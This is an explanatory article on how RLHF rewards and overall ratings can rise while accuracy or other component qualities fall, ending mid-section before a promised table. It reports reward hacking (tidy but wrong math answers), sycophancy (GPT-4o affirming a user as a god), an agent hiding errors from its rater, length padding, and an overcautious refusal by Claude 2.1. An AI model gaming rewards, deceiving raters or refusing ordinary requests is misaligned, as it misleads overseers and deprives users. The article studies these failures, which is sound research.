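# What a single overall rating hides: component qualities that fall while the reward rises

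## What is a single overall rating, and what does it mean to break it down?

Developers train language models, which generate text, and captioning models, which describe images, in stages. A language model first learns to imitate a very large body of human writing. Later stages push the model towards outputs that people find good, so developers need a measure of "good", which is very often a single number.

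An overall rating is one number, or one choice between two outputs, that stands for total quality. A component quality is one property of an output that can be scored separately, such as whether a summary is true to its source. Disaggregated evaluation means scoring each component quality instead of reporting only the overall rating. Papers on new training methods usually report a headline gain as their main result, meaning a rise in the overall rating or in the metric that the training optimized. A component quality can fall despite a headline gain, and readers can't tell from the single number whether one did.

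### Where the single number comes from

Some developers use an automatic metric, a formula that compares the output with one or more reference texts. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with its references. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, let p₁ to p₄ be the fraction of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. Then

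BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

The w's are weights. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference, so that an output of just a few safe words can't score highly. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference the output reproduces. Neither formula checks whether a statement is true, so an output that copies the reference but adds one "not" keeps most of its score.

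Such metrics can still track human judgment fairly well. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with users' votes on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. With five reference texts written by other language models, BLEU agreed with the users' choice 74.2% of the time. Two strong learned scorers did a few points better, and a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 65.1%. Human evaluators also found that models trained with BLEU as the reward were about as good as models trained with a learned scorer. An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), found lower agreement for ROUGE. It matched human labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on human choices. The references may explain part of the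 difference, since BLEU with a single reference from a weak model did worse than the longer-answer rule in the 2025 tests.

Human preference is the usual alternative. A labeler reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that labelers often mark how strongly they prefer one output, but that developers then commonly keep only which output won. The winner only has to be better than the other output, and both may be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers six things to consider (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style), roughly in order of weight, and warned them that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Each labeler weighed these privately, and only the resulting choice entered the training data.

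The third source is a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores one answer on a scale, picks the better of two, or scores an answer against a reference. Under a well-known judging prompt, which Lambert reprints, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then output one verdict: A, B or a tie. Judge models now supply training rewards as well as test results. For tasks that no program can easily check, DeepSeek replaced the conventional learned scorer with a judge model guided by rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). But high agreement with people on a fixed test does not guarantee a good training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), half-trained judges sometimes produced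 better models than the same judges did after more training.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human choices into a reward and trains a model to raise it. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train summarizers of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same procedure to a general assistant, InstructGPT. The procedure has three steps and starts from a model already trained on human-written examples of the task.

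1. Collect comparisons. Labelers see a prompt with two outputs and choose one. The summarization team released 64,832 such comparisons. The labels are noisy: labelers agreed with each other on about 72% of the training pairs.

2. Fit a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to predict the overall rating as a single score. Developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the output. They assume that the probability of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is then

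 loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score difference, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the reward model to close the gap.

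3. Train the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The full reward is

 R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

 π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces y in response to x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the subtraction. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

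If the policy has made an output ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is about 0.12 points, which is the logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) multiplied by β (0.05 in the main summarization runs). Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto one kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to the kind on which the reward model learned its scores. Their experiments support the second reason. When they trained policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, labelers at first liked the summaries better, then less, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

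The penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction. It is no larger for a shift towards unsupported claims than for an equally large shift away from them.

The loss in step 2 has a similar gap, because it includes which answer won and which lost but not why. A labeler may choose an answer because it is more complete or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, because it sounds confident even though it is wrong. Both choices enter the formula in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". A reward of 3 also means nothing on its own, since adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

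### The four component qualities

Suppose a model has to summarize this notice or answer questions about it: "The library will be closed from 3 to 14 March for roof repairs. Books due in that period can be returned until 21 March."

| Component quality | Meaning | A text that fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the output says is true, or the source text or image supports it | "The library closes from 3 to 14 March, and borrowers must return all books before then." Borrowers in fact have until 21 March. |
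| Completeness | The output includes the important content | "The library roof needs repairs." True, but the reader will still turn up to a locked door. |
| Fluency | The output reads as grammatical, coherent language | "Library 3 to 14 March closing roof, books due the period until 21 March is back." |
| Caution | The output declines, hedges or admits uncertainty when the situation calls for it | A visitor asks whether the café will stay open, and the model replies, "Yes, as usual." The notice does not mention a café. |

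Researchers also call accuracy "faithfulness" or "precision", and they call completeness "coverage" or "recall". The reply about the café is also a hallucination, meaning content that the source text, the image or the facts do not support.

A model can also be too cautious. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes. Lambert recalls that in 2023 the chatbot Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) Python programs on a server, saying that it should not recommend harming processes. Lambert says such refusals have since become less common.

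Scoring these qualities requires defining what the numbers mean. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers grade summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, using written descriptions of what scores meant. A summary that contained anything absent from the post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy. A summary that lacked at least one important piece of information got a 4 for coverage. Labelers judged overall quality separately and could consider all of these qualities and anything else they thought important. Other teams divide quality differently. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), for example, score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to tone and context in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*.

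### One comparison, worked through

For example, a model might answer the same question before training (answer A) and after training (answer B), with each answer scored from 1 to 7.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| Answer B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.00 |

The average rises by 0.67, so a paper that reported only the average would report an improvement. But accuracy falls by a point to 5, which under the summarization study's anchors means that the text now contains at least one thing its source does not.

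Whether B is better depends on how much weight the reader gives to accuracy and completeness. B scores three points higher than A on completeness and one point lower on accuracy, so A is better only for a reader who gives accuracy more than three times the weight of completeness, as a medical reader might well do. A plain average weights the two equally, whatever the reader's priorities. A labeler who picks B applies some weighting of their own, but the dataset records only that they picked B.

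Real labelers face such choices. In one comparison from Stiennon and colleagues, a woman had written that she dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother was absent from her life. One summary included doubts she had not expressed about whether to try on dresses at all, but it also covered her worries about her bridal party. The other summary was entirely accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this case out of ten to illustrate the trade-off, so it shows that the trade-off occurs but not how often.

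A more sophisticated reward model still has this problem if it outputs one number. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single score gives the policy one dimension of feedback, however complex the model that computes it. Wang and colleagues observe that a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can get similar scores for different reasons. As a remedy, they train a model on 95,017 comparisons with the preference loss from step 2, then freeze it and train five small scorers on top, one for each quality. They rank answers by the plain average of the five scores, which would still put B first in the table above, but the separate scores remain available to inspect.

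### Three things a rising score can mean

When an overall rating rises, all its components may have risen too. Stiennon and colleagues scored the components separately and found that their models trained on human feedback beat the supervised ones on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage.

The model may also have given up some of one quality for more of another, as the raters wanted. If its length or effort is fixed, it may have no other way to improve. When the same team moved from Reddit posts to news articles, it told labelers to put less emphasis on fluency. If fluency had then fallen in a model trained on those ratings, that would have been a deliberate tradeoff.

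Finally, a quality may fall even though nobody chose to lower it. In 2022, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But the first version of the training made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They then mixed some of the original text-prediction training back in, which greatly reduced the losses without changing the labelers' preference. This is good evidence that the labelers had not wanted the losses. The example is imperfect because the tests measured skill on other tasks, not the qualities of the answers that labelers had rated.

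Scoring each quality separately before and after training can show whether all of them rose or some fell. It cannot show whether raters would have accepted a fall, and their choices can mislead on that point. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so eager to agree that it affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate. Repeatedly choosing the warmer of two answers does not mean that a rater would accept a model that flatters delusions.

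## Why can the overall score rise while one quality falls?

Engineers who use reinforcement learning commonly assume that a model improves as long as its reward rises. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, point out that nobody has proved this for RLHF. The reward model, the policy and the final tests are separate, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they agree. Economists had already analyzed a version of this problem for human employees.

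### Workers paid for only some of their tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Piece rates in factories raise the same worry, because workers paid per item may make more items of lower quality if their employer can't easily measure quality.

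In the model, a worker divides a single pool of effort among several tasks, so putting more into one task makes it harder to put more into the others. The employer sees only noisy measures of some results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with those measures. The worker puts extra effort into whichever task earns the most for it. An unmeasured task earns no bonus, so a bonus for any other task draws effort away from it.

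It can therefore be best to pay no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor spends no time on the unmeasured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is then a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort to punctuality. They also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so the contractor will do some work without a bonus, and that people will divide that time as the employer asks.

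Whether a bonus does harm depends on how the tasks interact. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes the distinction. For a teacher whose work on higher-order thinking has no measure, the best bonus for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

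divided by a positive term that allows for measurement noise and the teacher's dislike of risk. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises with its own effort. For substitutes C₁₂ is positive, so the best bonus shrinks and can even become negative. For complements it grows.

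Accuracy and completeness can compete or improve together. In a summary of fixed length, adding another detail leaves less room to state the others precisely, but reading the source more carefully helps both. The comparison with employment is also limited because a fixed wage has no direct equivalent in training, since a policy learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output. The nearest equivalent is a strong KL penalty.

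### A reward that omits part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the outcome can get when a reward leaves something out. They make these assumptions:

- The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them.
- A resource constraint limits which states are attainable. More of any attribute uses up more of the resource.
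- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- The reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The system keeps raising its reward until it reaches the highest attainable value, or without end if there is none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, and get more reward, so the state would not be final. They note that this outcome may not be bad, since the minimum may be harmless.

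The second theorem gives conditions under which optimization can end at or below any chosen level of utility, however low. If the attainable states that are at least as good as the chosen level always form a closed and bounded region, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees this outcome. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, because each further unit of a rewarded attribute adds less utility for the resource it uses, until the exchange is no longer worthwhile.

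They illustrate this with a recommender system whose users have limited attention. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. When the reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Utility also eventually falls when the reward includes any other pair of attributes.

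The guarantee of a bad outcome fails if the reward covers every attribute, or if the omitted attributes can't fall low enough to do much damage. A summary's accuracy, rated from 1 to 7, can't fall below 1, so the "arbitrarily bad" conclusion doesn't literally hold for summaries, although the first theorem still implies that an omitted quality would fall to 1. The guarantee also fails if the system can't affect the omitted attributes, because any increase in a suitable reward then also raises utility. It fails, too, if a person keeps replacing the reward. If the steps are small and no resources are wasted, utility rises at each step when the person rewards the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use.

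Two other assumptions fit language models imperfectly. The first is that lowering an omitted attribute always makes room to raise the rewarded ones, which is untrue when the same skill produces both. The second is that optimization runs to the end, but developers usually stop earlier and add a KL penalty.

### An effort budget with two qualities

A small model shows how much damage a merely underweighted quality can suffer. Let a be the effort spent on accuracy and c the effort spent on completeness, with a + c = 1. Effort stands for whatever is limited, such as the words in a summary or the computation behind it. Each quality equals the square root of its effort, so returns diminish. The two qualities matter equally, but raters give accuracy a quarter of the weight of completeness (an invented figure; researchers have measured real weights):

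true value = √a + √c

rating = 0.25√a + √c

With equal effort, both qualities are √0.5 = 0.707. The rating is 0.884 and the true value is 1.414, the highest possible.

For a quality with weight w and effort e, extra effort raises the rating at a rate of w / (2√e). In the split that raters like best, this rate is the same for both qualities, because otherwise moving effort to the quality with the higher rate would raise the rating. So √e is proportional to w, and effort is proportional to the squared weight.

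The squared weights are 0.0625 and 1, so accuracy gets 0.0625 / 1.0625, or 5.9%, of the effort. Accuracy drops from 0.707 to 0.243, and completeness rises to 0.970. The rating rises 17% to 1.031, while the true value falls 14% to 1.213.

| Raters' weight on accuracy | Effort on accuracy | Accuracy | Completeness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.447 | 0.894 | 1.342 |
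| 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.243 | 0.970 | 1.213 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row illustrates the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with a floor of zero. In their recommender, as in this example, the squares of the qualities add up to a fixed total.

The direction of the shift is more reliable than its size, which depends on the assumption that quality is the square root of effort. That assumption is why effort is proportional to the squared weight. If quality were instead effort to the power p, with p between 0 and 1, effort would be proportional to the weight raised to 1/(1 − p). The exponent is 1.25 at p = 0.2 and 10 at p = 0.9, where accuracy would get almost no effort.

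*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* also covers the more general case in which the score drives only a fraction λ of the model's behaviour. The weight that governs effort is then λ times the raters' weight plus (1 − λ) times the true weight. With λ = 0.5, accuracy in the example above has an effective weight of 0.625 and falls only to 0.530. The paper proves that a quality outside the score never gets more than its ideal effort, whatever the shape of the diminishing returns. The loss is smaller if the quality depends partly on effort that the score does reward.

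The paper also proposes dividing each quality's effective weight by its true weight to predict, before release, which qualities will suffer. According to the paper, a quality gets too much effort if its ratio is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. That can't be right in general, because total effort is fixed, so even if every ratio were below 1, some quality would still get at least its ideal share. In the example, the ratio for completeness is exactly 1, yet its effort rises from 50% to 72%. Comparing the ratios with each other is still informative. The paper reports no experiments and leaves testing its predictions to future work.

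### Qualities that the score omits or underweights

A quality may be missing from the score because designers didn't think of it, because specifying it would take too much work, or because nobody knows how to build a reward for it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes these reasons from research on why business contracts are incomplete. ROUGE, for example, doesn't measure whether a summary is true. The remedy is to add the missing quality to the score.

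Giving a quality too little weight is a different mistake, and more judgments of the same kind won't correct it. Even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would still produce the result in the third row of the table. The weight may also suit the raters but not a particular reader. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves that if two sets of weights favour different answers, strong enough training on one set gives worse results, when judged by the other, than keeping a range of answers and choosing among them later. A medical reader could therefore get worse answers from a model trained on ordinary readers' ratings.

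### Qualities that raters cannot check

Raters may also care about accuracy but be unable to judge it. Suppose a rater gives accuracy full weight but can verify only a quarter of the claims and assumes the rest are true. Accuracy then affects the rating a quarter as much as it should, and the policy's best split again has accuracy at 0.243. It would be pointless to tell this rater to care more about accuracy, but access to the sources would help.

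Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case formally in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better under that belief. They prove that standard RLHF then rewards how good the behaviour looks to the rater. Suppose one policy looks best but isn't truly best, and another is truly best but doesn't look best. Compared with the second policy, the first must make the rater overestimate its results more (deceptive inflation), give up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it (overjustification), or do both.

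In two examples, a software agent installs programs while a rater reads the log. In the first, the agent can run a command that hides error messages. A rater who sees no error doesn't know whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried it. If the rater thinks hidden failures are unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In the second, the rater is suspicious of silence, so the agent learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. In small simulations, the point at which the agent switched behaviour matched the theory exactly in the first example and in all but four cases in the second. These tasks are tiny and artificial, so the results confirm the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it operates in chatbots.

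### Errors that appear only under strong optimization

A reward model that scores ordinary outputs accurately can still misjudge unusual ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Strong optimization moves outputs outside the range where the score and the goal agree. The change can be abrupt, so good results under mild optimization are a poor guide to results under strong optimization. The reward model can also learn a misleading clue. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy learns to write longer answers that are no better.

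*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as the true value plus an error and examines when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. That depends on how rare very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x². A policy that makes errors above 100 occur once in 100 outputs, instead of once in 10,000, raises its average reward by more than a point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.04. If it instead makes errors above a million occur once in a million outputs, the gain is about the same, but the divergence is about 0.00001. The KL penalty can therefore be almost zero while the reward gain remains. If the chance is e^(−x), which is light-tailed, reaching the same error frequencies requires a divergence of about 1 in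 both cases.

With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an enormous reward with almost no penalty but are no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty makes that value rise without limit, provided it has no upper bound. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found little to exploit. Using the best example in 1% of outputs would have added about 0.03 points to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35.

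That is only modestly reassuring, because the models were small and from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues say that independence probably fails in practice. It would fail, for instance, if a confident tone raised the score most when it hid a mistake.

The gain in reward from over-optimization can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines which. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases without the independence assumption. A possible remedy is to replace the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of rare, extreme rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed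 Rewards* (2026) proves that this keeps the reward bounded as long as the tails are not too heavy. The bound limits how far the score can inflate but doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise.

### Different qualities, same total

In the effort-budget example, an answer with accuracy 0.8 and completeness 0.6 has a rating of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8. An answer with accuracy 0 and completeness 0.8 also has a rating of 0.8, so the policy receives the same reward for both, even though the first has a true value of 1.4 and the second 0.8.

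Gans shows that the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore changes only if their rewards differ. If an accurate and an inaccurate answer get the same reward, and the starting model gave the inaccurate one ten times as often, the trained model will too.

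The same formula shows why errors in the reward matter more when the penalty is weak. An undeserved lead of one point multiplies the ratio by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 148 when β is 0.2. Gans proves that if the reward is correct, training improves results at any penalty strength. If the reward may be wrong, Gans recommends a stronger penalty.

One quality can fall while the total rises even when the rewards are equally weighted and reliably checked. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length, each worth up to 1 point. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned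 to write short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 possible points.

A correct answer that also met the other two requirements would have earned 3, so the reward still ranked the best behaviour first. But the policy failed to learn that behaviour. The algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average totals. Once nearly all the answers are tidy but wrong, few correct ones remain to reinforce. The causes above don't explain this failure, because the score included accuracy, weighted it equally and checked it by rule.

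### When everything can improve at once

All these trade-off arguments assume that resources are already fully used. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no component quality can rise without another falling. In the effort-budget model, this is the curve accuracy² + completeness² = 1. A model that starts below the curve can improve both accuracy and completeness.

If the starting model scores 0.2 on each quality, it uses only 8% of the available effort. Training it to the raters' favourite point would raise accuracy to 0.243 and completeness to 0.970, even though the raters' weights are just as wrong as before. A model that starts at 0.5 on each would end up less accurate, but its true value would still rise from 1.0 to 1.213, so a fall in one quality doesn't by itself show that the model got worse overall. A model may also gain accuracy early in training and lose it after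 reaching the frontier, so comparing only the first and last versions can miss the turning point.

Yuan and colleagues found that, with equal, fixed weights, the weak DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved on all three qualities on average across three mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. The stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct became less accurate, falling from 55.9% to 37.5%, while the average of its three scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4. This loss of accuracy was avoidable, because when the weights shifted during training towards whichever rewards were lagging, Qwen's accuracy reached 60.7% and its format and length scores also rose.

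## Which qualities do people's overall ratings underweight?

The effort-budget example used an invented weight for accuracy. To estimate real weights, researchers collect an overall rating and separate component scores for the same outputs, then fit a regression that predicts the rating from the scores. A quality's weight is how much the predicted rating changes when its score changes and the other scores stay the same.

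### Ten kinds of error and one score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

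| Error | What the crowdworkers looked for | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False statements, whatever the request said | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Misstating or changing information from the request | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Going off topic | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeating items or phrases | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Ignoring a required format or length | 2.6% |
| Refusal | Declining a reasonable request | 1.9% |
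| Contradiction | Contradicting itself | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% |
| Scope | Acting like a person, or offering impossible actions | 0.7% |
| Harm | Unsafe or offensive content | 0.3% |

Factuality and inconsistency both belong to accuracy as defined earlier. Hosking and colleagues estimated the weights with a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero. In its usual form, it chooses the weights w that minimize

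(1/2n) × Σ(score − predicted score)² + α × Σ|w|

where n is the number of outputs and α, here 0.01, sets the price of each unit of weight. Refusal lowered the overall score most. Factuality and inconsistency lowered it too, but far less. Four kinds of error got no weight, and these were also the rarest. Harm, fluency and scope errors were so rare that Hosking and colleagues left them out of their later experiments.

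A weight of zero for a rare error is weak evidence that people don't care about it. If errors occur independently of each other, the penalty term pulls a weight towards zero by about α / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs with the error. For an error in 1% of outputs, the pull is a full point on the five-point scale, so bad grammar could have lowered an answer's rating by most of a point and still received a weight of zero. The pull is about 0.5 points for refusal and 0.2 for factuality, so refusal received the largest weight even though the penalty shrank its weight more than factuality's.

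Some of the gap between refusal and factuality may come from noise in the error labels, which makes a predictor look weaker than it is. Crowdworkers agreed almost perfectly about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) but less about factuality (0.64).

### Wrong prompts and confident tones

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these misplaced answers below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Misplacing an answer makes it irrelevant and inconsistent with the request but doesn't change whether its claims are true, and crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked misplaced answers down for factuality and self-contradiction, though not for repetition, refusal or formatting.

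Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of each answer and then find more errors in the answers they dislike. If so, the regression may even overstate how much real factual errors affect the overall score, because a bad impression both lowers that score and leads people to mark more factual errors.

Another experiment tested whether tone affects judgments of accuracy. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive way. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 new outputs, and the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out refusals:

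| Tone | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the confident answers, but crowdworkers found the fewest there. Inconsistency errors followed the same pattern. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate.

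The researchers' rates are rough. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five sets of instructions, each rate comes from about 60 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. They were also testing their own hypothesis and admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain.

Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't establish that either trait raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assertive.

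Hosking and colleagues also suggest that RLHF increases assertiveness more than it increases quality, but the evidence is weak. At the same quality score, responses from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without RLHF. The two models also differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could explain the difference. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that a proper test would start from equivalent base models.

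### How much of the reward is length?

Length is easier to measure than assertiveness, and it had already complicated earlier results: Stiennon and colleagues had to control for it when they compared summaries. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences:

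- WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human choices between them.
- Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes.
- RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote the better and worse replies on instruction, so no person chose between them.

For each dataset, they grouped the outputs from before and after training by length, in bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and calculated how much the reward had risen within each band. Any further gain must come from a shift towards longer outputs.

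| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from length. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain that remained when comparing answers of equal length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

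The last row of the table comes from a more drastic test. Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Training with a reward for length alone did about as well as training with the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were language models simulating human choices, and they may favour long answers, but the length of the answers doesn't fully explain the wins. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the length-trained models. They argue that the KL penalty discourages padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. Some of the improvement from the length reward may therefore have come from more complete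 answers.

The reward models were the main source of the length bias. In WebGPT's data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. The reward models learned poorly from most comparisons and were most confident on those where length predicted the winner. Removing the length imbalance from the data helped only on Stack. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly fell.

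Not all preference data favors longer answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no clear difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected. They had capped answers at 128 tokens, so raters had less variation in length to reward.

### What votes and judge models have rewarded since

The largest recent estimate gives accuracy more weight than Hosking and colleagues' results suggest. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed about 115,000 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They used a judge model to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and found that accuracy affected votes more than length, formatting or tone did.

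Most of that effect is at the bottom of the scale. The table shows how often an average user would choose the first of two answers that differ in only one respect.

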